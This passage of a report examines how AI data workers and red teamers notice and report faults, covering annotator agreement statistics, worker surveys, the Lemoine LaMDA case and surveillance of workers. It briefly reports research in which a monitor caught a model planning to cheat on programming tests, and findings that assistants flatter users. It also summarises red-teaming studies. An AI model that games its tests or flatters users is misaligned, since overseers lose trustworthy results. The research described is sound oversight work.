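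The legal consequences took much longer. Customers brought a class action in August 2019, and Apple agreed to settle it for $95 million around the start of 2025, without admitting wrongdoing. Customers could claim up to $20 per device. Thomas Le Bonniec, who had worked on the recordings for a subcontractor in Cork, took his evidence to European regulators in 2020. A French human rights group later included it in a complaint, and Paris prosecutors opened an investigation in October 2025, more than six years after the first report.

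The Siri case is stronger evidence than the other privacy case that workers' disclosures can change a product, because Apple quickly gave users a new choice. It also shows that workers can find a serious problem without understanding the AI system, since the contractors only had to recognise that a conversation was private.

### Google's raters, from 2023 to 2025

Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for Google through the vendor Appen, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that raters had to work so fast that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, could become a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. That July, Bloomberg reported that raters had as little as three minutes for some tasks. An example in their instructions concerned the right dose of a blood pressure drug, where a hurried approval could hurt somebody.

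Google said that Appen was responsible for the raters' working conditions and that ratings were only one of many ways it tested its systems for accuracy.

A year later, Google added AI-written summaries to its search results in the United States. Some became notorious within days, including one that recommended putting glue on pizza and another that recommended eating rocks. Google had tested the feature extensively, including with red teaming. It blamed the errors mainly on odd questions that little serious material on the web addressed, and on the system's failure to recognise jokes and satire.

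Stackhouse was right that Google would release a faulty AI product, but the letter is weak evidence that raters foresaw this fault, because it concerned a different product and a different cause. Almost any company that released a chatbot in 2023 was going to have some embarrassing failures, so a general prediction of trouble was likely to come true. The warning about time limits was more useful, because a regulator could have checked it against Appen's records whether or not a scandal followed.

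Another complaint was also easy to check. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic, another of Google's vendors, had stopped letting raters skip questions that required specialist knowledge. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Raters worried that the chatbot would become less accurate on subjects such as health. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are one of many measures of how well they work. An outsider would need Google's internal data to tell how much the change mattered.

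In September 2025, Wired reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products. Some had been campaigning over pay and working conditions. Two filed complaints with the US labour board, alleging they were dismissed, one for raising questions about pay and the other for speaking up for colleagues. Google said the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors.

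These claims of retaliation don't concern reports of faults in a model. The dismissals also had a plausible commercial reason, since internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. Some raters could have been dismissed for that reason and others for complaining, because a company cutting 200 jobs can include people who have complained.

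### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

Blake Lemoine's warning is the one that experts most widely regard as a false alarm. Lemoine, a Google engineer, began testing the unreleased chatbot LaMDA in late 2021 to see whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. After many conversations with it, he came to believe it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. In April 2022 he sent executives a document setting out his case.

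Google had ethicists and engineers review Lemoine's claim, and they concluded that the evidence was against it. Lemoine then consulted a lawyer on LaMDA's behalf and contacted congressional staff. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and he told his story to The Washington Post in June 2022. Google dismissed him the next month.

Blake Lemoine's main evidence that LaMDA was sentient was a transcript in which it described having feelings and a fear of being switched off. He had assembled the transcript from several conversations, and some of his questions assumed the answer. He told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A program that continues text plausibly would be expected to agree. The writer Janelle Shane showed this by interviewing another language model as if it were a squirrel, and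 it described its life in the trees.

Shane's experiment shows that such a transcript is worthless as evidence of sentience, but it doesn't prove that LaMDA had no experiences. There was no agreed test for that, and there still isn't. An investigator can usually expose an ordinary false alarm by repeating the request, but without such a test, even an independent investigator with full access to LaMDA could have said only that Lemoine's evidence was poor.

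Lemoine had an engineer's training, access to the model and months of practice with it. Long exposure seems to have made him more confident but not more accurate, and a scheme that gave extra weight to experienced testers' reports would have done the same for his.

The case also shows why protection from retaliation should not depend on whether a report is correct. Even if Google was right about LaMDA, firing the person who raised the question could have discouraged other employees from speaking up. But Google said it fired Lemoine for breaching confidentiality, and an independent office that could receive such reports in confidence might have given him another place to raise his concern.

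### Why these cases exaggerate how often workers are right

Journalists have much more reason to report a warning that came true than one that a company rightly ignored, such as a tester's mistaken impression that an update feels slightly off. Lemoine's claim was an exception because a report of a sentient machine is news even when it is probably false.

To see how much this can distort the picture, suppose a company releases 100 updates, ten of which have a serious fault. Its testers have vague doubts about eight of the ten bad updates, but also about 45 of the 90 good ones. Only the bad updates cause a scandal, so the public hears only that the testers had doubts about eight of those ten. But the testers had doubts about 53 updates altogether, and only 15% of those were bad. It would have been sensible for the company to look harder at all 53, but not to cancel them.

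We don't know whether OpenAI's testers are better or worse than this. OpenAI could find out by recording the testers' impressions before every launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

Problems that companies catch early are just as hard to see from outside. A company has little reason to announce that a routine test stopped a bad update, so published failures make its checks look worse than they are. Some research, however, does show what such checks can find. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described using one AI model to monitor the written reasoning of another during training. The monitor detected plans to cheat on programming tests, which a rater who saw only the finished code could easily have missed.

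Sycophancy is one fault that tests caught after raters had missed it. In 2023, two years before the GPT-4o update, Anthropic researchers reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that all five AI assistants they tested tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They also found that the people who compared answers sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. By choosing such answers, raters had probably helped train the fault into the models.

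The two privacy cases hold up best against these doubts. Contractors reported private recordings at two companies, seven years apart, and neither company denied that people were reviewing them. The workers described what they had seen and heard, and didn't have to predict anything or judge whether an answer was correct.

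## How reliable annotators' and red teamers' judgments are

Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes more judgment than recognising a private recording, and raters often disagree. If their opinions were mostly noise, giving them more power to report would produce many false alarms and few useful warnings. Recent studies suggest that raters are much more reliable on some questions than on others, and that some of their disagreements contain information an overseer would want.

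### How researchers measure agreement

Counting how often two raters agree can be misleading, because raters who call almost everything safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this chance agreement.

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 10 | 5 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 answers. Each rater calls 15% of the answers harmful, so two people labelling at random at that rate would both say "harmful" 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both say "safe" 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). They would therefore agree on 74.5% of answers by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the raters close:

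kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 moderate.

The same 90% agreement can give a much lower kappa when harm is rare. If the raters agreed that one answer was harmful and 89 were safe, and each rater alone flagged five of the remaining ten, kappa would be only about 0.11. This matters to an overseer because Rater B would then confirm only one of the six answers that Rater A flagged, compared with 10 of 15 in the table.

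### How far raters agree about harm

Raters agree best when they know exactly what to look for. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people used a safety criterion written for each case to judge 216 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on a computer. They agreed on 210 (97%). Chance can inflate raw agreement like this, but the result is still very good.

Borderline cases are harder to judge. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports agreement between annotators at a kappa of 0.55 for 225 requests to chatbots, drawn from those a strong automated safety filter had misclassified. When annotators disagreed, they were usually one step apart on a four-point scale.

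The same raters can look reliable or unreliable depending on the statistic used. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, analysed more than 82,000 harm ratings by trained annotators. For GPT-4o's answers, the annotators gave the same rating 79% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was 0.94. For GPT-5's answers, they gave the same rating 62% of the time, but alpha was only 0.28. Another statistic, designed for ratings that fall mostly in one category, was 0.93 for GPT-5's answers.

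Across all the models, annotators mostly disagreed about whether an answer was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful", and extreme disagreements were very rare. So these annotators would probably agree about a glaring fault, but might not agree on which of many mild answers was the worst.

Ford and colleagues work for Appen, which sells annotation and has an interest in showing that annotators are reliable. Their figures should also be read with caution, because *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), an account of the project's first phase, gave an alpha of 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, whereas the later paper gives 0.28.

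Professionals' ratings can be unreliable too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers about mental health after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight measures, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about answers on psychosis, suicide and self-harm, and least about answers on attention deficit disorder.

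Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were applying different principles, not making mistakes. One gave a high mark for respecting boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy. In 96% of the cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave an answer four out of five on this measure, the strict one gave it two. Three people can't represent a profession, and low reliability scores partly reflect how similar the answers were. But a company that averaged these marks would get a standard that none of the three psychiatrists held.

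Experts can also agree on one quality of an answer and disagree on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts had a kappa of 0.80 on whether a chatbot's reply was soothing, but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Even so, raters who were asked to flag sycophancy through a reporting channel would need a careful definition of excessive agreement.

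### Which disagreements are errors

An overseer needs to know why raters disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes, each of which needs a different response:

- **Raters misunderstand the task or do it badly.** They need clearer instructions, training or quality checks.
- **The policy is ambiguous.** The company needs to rewrite it.
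- **Raters hold different values.** Somebody has to decide whose view should count, and more training won't settle that.

They looked for these causes in DICES, a collection of ratings that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published in *DICES Dataset* (2023) to show how views of chatbot safety differ. In its main part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most safety datasets at the time had only three to five ratings per conversation.

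Oesterling and colleagues built a simple model of each rater's apparent rules and compared it with one based on safety experts' labels. Some raters had mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful statement, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly define them as safe. A company that treated the second group as inaccurate would miss a gap in its own rules.

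Some of the apparent differences in principle may be carelessness, which the analysis can't fully separate out. Aroyo and colleagues had discarded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues count 43,050 ratings, which is 350 times 123, so they seem to have kept those 19.

Other evidence suggests that unclear material causes much of the disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows that AI models disagree with one another much more about texts that divide human annotators. Handing the work to AI would therefore not eliminate the hard cases.

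### How background affects judgments

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people for *Whose View of Safety?*, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images and the requests behind them. Overall agreement was only 0.24, but the researchers had deliberately favoured images that earlier raters disagreed about.

Background made a fairly small difference to the average rating. A randomly chosen Black rater would report more personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure for women compared with men was 55%. Ethnicity and gender therefore help little in predicting how a person will rate a particular image.

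Small differences can still change which images a company catches. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed. Raters trained in safety policy and two automated classifiers also missed many bias cases that the diverse raters considered harmful. This comparison treats the diverse raters' judgments as the standard, so it shows what the usual checks miss but can't prove that the diverse raters were right.

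Outsiders can also see harm where members of the targeted group see none. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the targeted group rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than annotators from those groups did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did. Including members of the targeted group could therefore reduce both false alarms and missed faults.

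Personal experience is only part of the explanation, however. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women gave AI images higher harm scores than men did, and that the depiction of women in some of the images did not explain the difference.

Companies usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the DICES dataset had concerns that the overall majority outvoted. Majority voting is acceptable when the disagreement comes from a simple error, but an overseer who wants to discover unfamiliar harms should record the minority's objections and look for patterns in them.

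### What non-specialists find

Finding a way to make a system fail is harder than rating an answer. Two studies tested whether people without special training could do it, although both used university students rather than data workers.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students a tool for examining Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into images. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three-quarters of the students' 164 reports involved such comparisons. A rater who sees one answer at a time could easily miss the same fault, so access to more outputs may help as much as training.

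Ten people who evaluate AI systems in industry then reviewed the findings and considered the reports useful, especially the explanations of why something was harmful and to whom. But professionals didn't audit the same model alongside the students, so we don't know how many of these harms professionals would have missed. The students had also seen examples from expert audits, and some of them submitted close variations. Race and gender accounted for more than two-thirds of the labels they gave to affected groups, while combinations such as disability and education received none.

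Deng and colleagues paid 84 other people to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers understood why the reporter thought the output was harmful. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most checkers didn't, possibly because few checkers belonged to the same group as the reporter. Requiring a second person to confirm every report could therefore discard some of the most distinctive ones.

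The other study found that amateurs had little success as attackers. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. On average, the students succeeded in 4.0% of their attempts without help. AI assistants that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports raised this to 14.2%, but 35 students never succeeded, with or without help.

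Twelve minutes is short, and a worker who did this every day would probably improve. In the session with AI help, even the attacks students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, perhaps because the students had learned from the AI's suggestions. The results suggest that companies can't replace skilled red teamers with a few untrained volunteers, but recruiting many people and training them might still work.

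### Careless work and work done by AI

Some workers use AI to make the judgments that companies pay them to make. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that vendors dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for having AI do their work. One contractor said that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it immediately removes workers when it confirms they have done this. These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

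Vendors' methods of catching cheats may also produce false accusations. An internal document told reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than use AI detection software, which is unreliable. One sign reviewers look for is finishing very quickly. The document also told them not to explain their suspicions, because that would help cheats hide. This secrecy makes sense for enforcement, but a skilled, honest worker would have trouble answering the charge, and a vendor could use the same secrecy to remove someone who complains.

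Even honest people may stop judging for themselves when an AI writes the first draft. In Park and colleagues' experiment, one assistant flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, although the researchers counted only 51 as successful attacks. For 264 of those 275 flags, the student recorded the same type of failure as the assistant. Students also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. One said they hadn't spent much time thinking about the AI-assisted reports. An overseer who read such reports would mostly be getting the AI's opinion under a person's name. Raters who relied on the same AI would also make the same mistakes, as raters with the same guidelines do.

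Low pay and tight time limits probably contribute to careless work, and many US data workers surveyed by the Communications Workers of America complained of rushed targets. Rastogi and colleagues, by contrast, paid $22.50 for a session that averaged 37 minutes, or about $36 an hour. Annotators may therefore agree more often in well-paid research than in commercial work that pays a few cents a task. But none of these studies varied pay or quotas at random, so we can't say how many errors low pay or quotas cause.

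Some incentives punish careful workers. Rothschild and colleagues describe customers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who rejected legitimate work in bulk to get extra labour without paying for it. A vendor that scores raters by how often they match the majority also penalises anyone who is alone in noticing a fault. A better task design would give raters an "unsure" option and space to explain unusual answers, as Rastogi and colleagues did, and would pay them for the time this takes.

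One contractor told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately sabotaged the training. A malicious rater could corrupt the feedback that a model learns from, so companies are right to check ratings before using them.

### Workers who leak

The access that makes data workers useful witnesses also lets them expose other people's private information. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that data workers in Venezuela had posted images to private online groups where they discussed their work. The images came from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, and one showed a woman on the toilet. iRobot, which had sent the images to Scale AI for labelling, said that the people using the test devices were paid collectors and employees who had agreed to send it video.

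The workers who posted these images violated the woman's privacy, and they weren't trying to expose wrongdoing. But the images also showed the public that intimate pictures from inside a home could reach freelance workers on another continent, which few people had known.

A leak in September 2026 was closer to whistleblowing. Cox's publication, 404 Media, used internal documents and an interview with a worker to reveal that hundreds of contractors were reading real people's ChatGPT conversations, which can include personal information, for an OpenAI effort called Project Lily. The contractors rate ChatGPT's answers and check, among other things, that they are not too sycophantic. Cox's later sources weren't allowed to speak to the press either, but breaking confidentiality doesn't make their accounts false, and internal documents are easier to verify than memories.

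Workers could often report a privacy problem without copying the private material. For example, a rater who sees a private image could give an independent investigator the task number and a short description, and the investigator could then require the company to produce the image. This would protect the person in the image better than a screenshot would, but it requires an investigator with access to the company's records.

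### Problems that need experts or automated tests

Testing for dangerous capabilities is still a job for specialists, partly because a model may be able to do things that never come up in ordinary ratings. But a rater who sees what looks like instructions for making a chemical weapon can give the specialists a reason to start testing.

Automated tests can cover far more answers than people can, and they spare workers from reading disturbing material. But automated judges also disagree with one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares three judges and finds kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. One flagged far fewer answers than the others about cyberattacks and financial crime, but more about chemical weapons and explosives.

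An automated judge can also be consistent but wrong. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), each AI judge gave very similar ratings across five runs. But when one of them, GPT-4o, disagreed with clinicians, it was most often because it assigned a high potential for harm to a response they considered best practice.

Automated red teaming is probably reducing the share of failures that humans see first. Park and colleagues describe systems in which one AI model writes the attacks, scores the results and adjusts its strategy with little human involvement. Companies may be automating ordinary rating too, as at GlobalLogic. But AI companies don't publish how much testing they have automated, and they still use a lot of human labour. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, some OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors.

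The greater danger is that people will see only what an automated filter selects. They can't report faults the filter misses, and AI models may have the same blind spots as the systems they test. In Park and colleagues' experiment, for example, the assistants and the shopping chatbot all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5. Companies could reduce this risk by regularly giving raters a random sample of unfiltered answers.

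### Which witness for which problem

The evidence on judgment mainly concerns the power to report, but some witnesses would be of little use without other powers.

| Problem | Best-placed witness | What the witness needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid work, threats or distress | The workers affected | An independent place to report |
| Private material in the data | Labellers who handle it | A way to report without copying it, and an investigator who can check consent |
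| Confusing or harmful instructions | Raters who follow them | Access to the full policy, and a record of minority objections |
| Stereotypes and insults | Raters from the group concerned | Access to enough outputs to make comparisons |
| Errors in medical or legal advice | Several professionals in that field | Time to explain their disagreements |
| Sycophancy and odd changes in behaviour | In-house testers, supported by automated tests | A say in whether the model launches |
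| Ways around a model's safeguards | Skilled red teamers, with automated help | Freedom to try attacks that nobody assigned |
| Dangerous capabilities | Specialists in secure facilities | Power to investigate the model directly |

Annotators and red teamers are poorly placed to notice harm that builds up slowly. A psychiatrist who reads a single reply or a rater who sees one conversation can't tell whether the user becomes more isolated over the following months. Users, their families and their doctors are more likely to notice, so a channel meant to catch this kind of harm would have to accept reports from them too.

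## What data workers and red teamers say they can see and report

Workers who notice a fault can do little about it if they don't know whose product it is or are afraid to mention it. Unions and researchers have asked data workers and red teamers about both problems, but have mostly studied pay and working conditions. Neither of the two main surveys counted the faults workers reported or how many of them the companies fixed.

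The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity ran the larger survey in the United States, which also included 15 interviews. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, worked with the African Content Moderators Union on a questionnaire. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed people who carry out or manage red teaming. GIZ followed its report on working conditions with one on how software manages workers.

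| Study | How they found people | Who took part | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Workers of America | Social media and worker networks, after a trial with union members | 160 US workers at 28 vendors | The union campaigns for the changes it recommends |
| Pidoux and colleagues | The union sent out the link | 81 people, of whom 78 were content moderators and 67 were out of work | Five of the eight authors belong to the union's steering committee |
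| Ren and colleagues | Social networks, then referrals | 17 people in China, over half with less than a year's experience | Small sample, with unnamed employers |
| GIZ | Interviews and consultations with organisers, researchers, journalists and others | For the second report, more than 35 interviews and three group discussions | Few figures from workers themselves |

People who follow a union or have lost their jobs probably have more complaints than other workers. But the most frightened workers may not answer, and one in ten US respondents would not name their employer. The US report also gives some inconsistent figures, such as both 23% and 19% for the share of independent contractors.

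In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers research their own workplaces and publish what they find. Their testimony is detailed, but it can't show how common a problem is.

### Which company, and for what purpose

Many raters at established vendors know who the customer is. Kirn Gill II, who works for the vendor Telus, told the Communications Workers of America that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and that he ranks the results. But one person who had labelled satellite images still wondered what the customer did with them.

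In Africa, even a worker's employer can be unclear. Pidoux and colleagues asked workers which company their contracts named. Of the 68 who answered, 48 named Sama and 15 named Facebook or Meta, often alongside a vendor. Four named only Facebook or Meta, and the researchers couldn't confirm who had employed them. The union said that some contracts describe people who label data and moderate content as "customer service representatives". A worker with such a contract might struggle to convince a regulator that they had worked on AI.

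### Faults in the models and faults in the checking

The 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about difficulties at work most often listed low pay (56 people) and high emotional stress (54). But the questionnaire covered jobs, contracts and working conditions, so it couldn't show whether moderators had also noticed faults in AI systems.

In the US survey, 74% of workers were concerned that AI spreads disinformation and 54% about surveillance. These are opinions about AI's effects on society, which people outside the industry share, and they don't show what faults the workers had seen.

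Some workers described specific faults. One who rates medical answers for a GlobalLogic subcontractor said that a model had recommended ginkgo, a herbal supplement, for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause, and called this completely false. But the American Academy of Neurology said in a 2013 guideline that ginkgo probably helps, although the evidence came only from hospital patients with schizophrenia. The worker was right to worry that users might treat themselves instead of seeing a doctor, but an investigator would need a specialist's help to separate that concern from the false alarm.

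Workers' reports are more reliable when they describe faults in the checking itself. A Telus worker who checks YouTube videos said the company pays for only five minutes of checking, even when a video lasts three hours. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said managers told raters who didn't know an answer to ask Google's Gemini instead of doing their own research. Such complaints about working conditions can also reveal safety risks. An auditor who saw only the finished ratings would miss both faults, but an investigator could confirm them from time records and instructions.

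Pay can distort red teaming too. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform described tasks that gave testers two hours to make an AI system fail and paid nothing if they didn't. If a success pays $40 and every attempt takes the full two hours, a tester who succeeds 80% of the time earns $16 an hour. If improvements to the model cut the success rate to 40%, the tester earns $8 an hour. Testers therefore have more reason to pass off a trivial failure as a serious one as the model gets safer.

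Other Outlier contractors have raised concerns about tasks that involved scraping social media and handling sensitive personal data, according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper.

### Where workers' complaints go

Workers often take their problems to a support desk or a supervisor. In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. One Outlier worker emailed support about a suspension and got what looked like an automated reply. The worker then wrote to a favourite manager just to say goodbye, and that manager got the suspension lifted three months after it began.

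GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a worker under strain could talk to a supervisor about a lighter workload. GIZ warns that when software replaces supervisors, workers may have nobody to ask. A sympathetic manager can help, but having one is a matter of luck, and workers need another option when the manager is the problem.

Proving that an AI tool is at fault may not change anything either. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, said the client complains about errors that its own AI tool introduced. The writers search through old versions of the text to prove where each error came from, but still have to fix it. Those old versions would be valuable to an independent investigator.

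Collective complaints about pay have been more successful. In 2023, with the union's support, Google raters who had earned as little as $10 an hour won a raise to $14. The union's report gives no comparable example of raters getting a model fixed.

### When red teamers find too much

Red teamers are allowed to look for faults, but companies may not welcome what they find. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious fault can mean expensive rework and a delay.

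One tester's team discovered that it could pause the sensors behind an AI weather forecasting system. Managers had at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and thought they might help promote the product on social media, but they later ordered the testers to stop. The tester said the managers were furious and wanted the "blue team", the people defending the system, to win. Another tester's boss had hinted at wanting the same result on the fifth day of an exercise. These accounts come only from the testers.

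Other red teamers had little freedom to begin with. One at a social media company worked from an assigned list of keywords, and the team discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would aim to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

These testers had some power to investigate but could not impose consequences. University researchers seemed freer, and two described reporting their findings directly to regulators.

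Greater access can also have a drawback. One researcher said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. A company could address this by giving some testers full access and others none.

### Why workers stay silent

Fear is the best-documented reason. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about their difficulties, 52 (83%) said they feared reprisal for speaking up. Another 18 skipped the question, but even if none of them had been afraid, the share would still be 64%. More than 70% of respondents from each of the two main vendors in the sample, Sama and Majorel Kenya, reported this fear. But these figures can't represent the whole industry, because the union chose whom to contact.

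Insecure contracts make retaliation easy, because a vendor can punish workers by not renewing their contracts. Of 63 people who described their contract status, 15 had contracts of less than three months and seven had no contract.

Strict confidentiality agreements were a problem for 42 of the 63. Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* quotes a Colombian moderator who had nightmares about the material but feared that discussing it in therapy would break the NDA. The law limits what an NDA can forbid, but workers who don't know those limits may stay silent anyway.

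Isolation can't explain all of this silence. Only three of the 67 people who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked were fully remote, yet fear was widespread. Some remote workers in the US study had also made friends with colleagues. Bringing workers together might help them organise, but it wouldn't remove their fear of losing their jobs.

Neither survey reported results on visas. Researchers should ask about them, because Grittner and Johnson found that US workplace safety complaints fell when immigration enforcement increased.

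### How tracking undermines anonymous reports

An anonymous hotline offers little protection if the vendor can work out who used it. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with data protection regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb says that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, tracks them invasively and requires them to go through biometric checks to earn money.

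*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints also allege that Scale AI never answered workers' requests for their own data. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole session.

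Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said a separate tool, which records time and screen activity on some projects, runs only if workers choose to activate it. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

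noyb's main grievances do not include using the data to identify workers who report problems. But detailed tracking would make this much easier. Suppose that 200 raters saw a dangerous answer and one of them reported it anonymously. The vendor could check who had copied the text and who had spent unusually long on it. If one rater in ten did each of these things, and the two were unrelated, only about two of the 200 would have done both. The identity checks would then link those two accounts to real names.

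Platforms have good reason to verify workers' identities. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a messaging group whose organiser claimed to have verified Outlier accounts for the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A vendor can do these checks without knowing who contacts an outside channel. An independent office could take reports through its own website, ask workers to use their own phones, and confirm for itself that each person had worked on the project. It could then delete their names, as NASA does with pilots.

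Companies can also agree to track less. In 2024, workers who do Google Help projects for Accenture won a union contract that bans software for monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements.

### The mental strain of red teaming

Tests of a model record whether an attack succeeded but not how it affected the person who carried it out. Red teamers told Ren and colleagues that most companies offered them no formal psychological support. One said their company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Another felt guilty about adding to colleagues' distress. A third said the repetitive labelling of harmful content was mentally exhausting, and that it was meant to train automated tools that might eventually spare people this work.

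Companies may also divide the strain unfairly. One of the two women interviewed said that when men became uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography, managers gradually gave the work to women. This is a single account from one company, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The study also didn't measure symptoms or compare red teamers with people in other jobs.

US data workers in general also get little support. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 62% said their employer offered no mental health services, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent on disturbing content. Eleven percent said they would lose their job if they refused to sign a consent form for such content.

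An audit could record how many hours each tester spends on disturbing material, how many testers ask to move to other work, and whether they lose pay when they do. Kirk suggested moving people to other work at the same pay after six months to a year.

### Workers who like the job

Many data workers want to keep their jobs and improve them. Respondents to the US survey valued working from home and setting their own hours, and 34% reported a disability. One had switched to remote work after catching COVID three times at a campus job. A Telus worker said the job "could be perfect" if the company fixed some of its problems.

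Some also see disturbing work as worthwhile. A former victims' advocate always volunteers for sensitive tasks, although they sometimes shake her faith in humanity. A red teamer in China described the work as very meaningful. The African moderators who worked with Pidoux and colleagues object to their working conditions, not to moderation itself.

None of these studies reports how many workers would want a monitoring role. More than half of the US respondents had another job, and some were caring for children while they worked, so they might have little time for committee meetings. People who can only work from home may be especially afraid of losing the job. A monitoring scheme would need to pay workers who take on a formal role and let everyone else report problems without taking one on.

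## Channels and legal protections open to AI data workers today

Some crowd workers already monitor customers without pay. Turkopticon is a free browser add-on for people who do small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Customers there can reject a finished task, keep the work and pay nothing, and the worker has no right of appeal. Turkopticon lets workers score each customer from one to five on communication, generosity, fairness and promptness, and it shows the scores next to the customer's tasks. By November 2013, about 8,700 workers had reviewed some 23,000 customers.

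These ratings could easily have been worthless, because anyone can post one and nobody verifies it. Workers who find a generous customer also have a reason not to rate them, since other workers may take the limited number of tasks that customer posts.

### What the Turkopticon experiments found

Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, first tested whether workers act on the ratings. They created 36 customer accounts and wrote reviews that gave 12 a good reputation and 12 a bad one, leaving the other 12 with no reviews. Over three days, the accounts took turns offering the same 20-cent task, finding the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Accounts with good reviews received finished work about twice as fast as those with bad reviews. They also seemed to receive it faster than accounts with no reviews, though that difference was less certain.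 The quality of the work was about the same.

On the third afternoon, a worker noticed that the 24 reviewed accounts looked alike and warned others on Reddit that the reviews were probably fake. The worker was right, but people had already completed more than 1,300 of the tasks.

A second experiment tested whether real ratings were accurate. One research assistant chose tasks according to the customer's reputation, and another did the work without knowing that reputation. They submitted 598 tasks.

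| Customer's reputation | Tasks rejected | Average wait for a decision | Hourly pay, counting rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.3% | 1.7 days | $2.83 |
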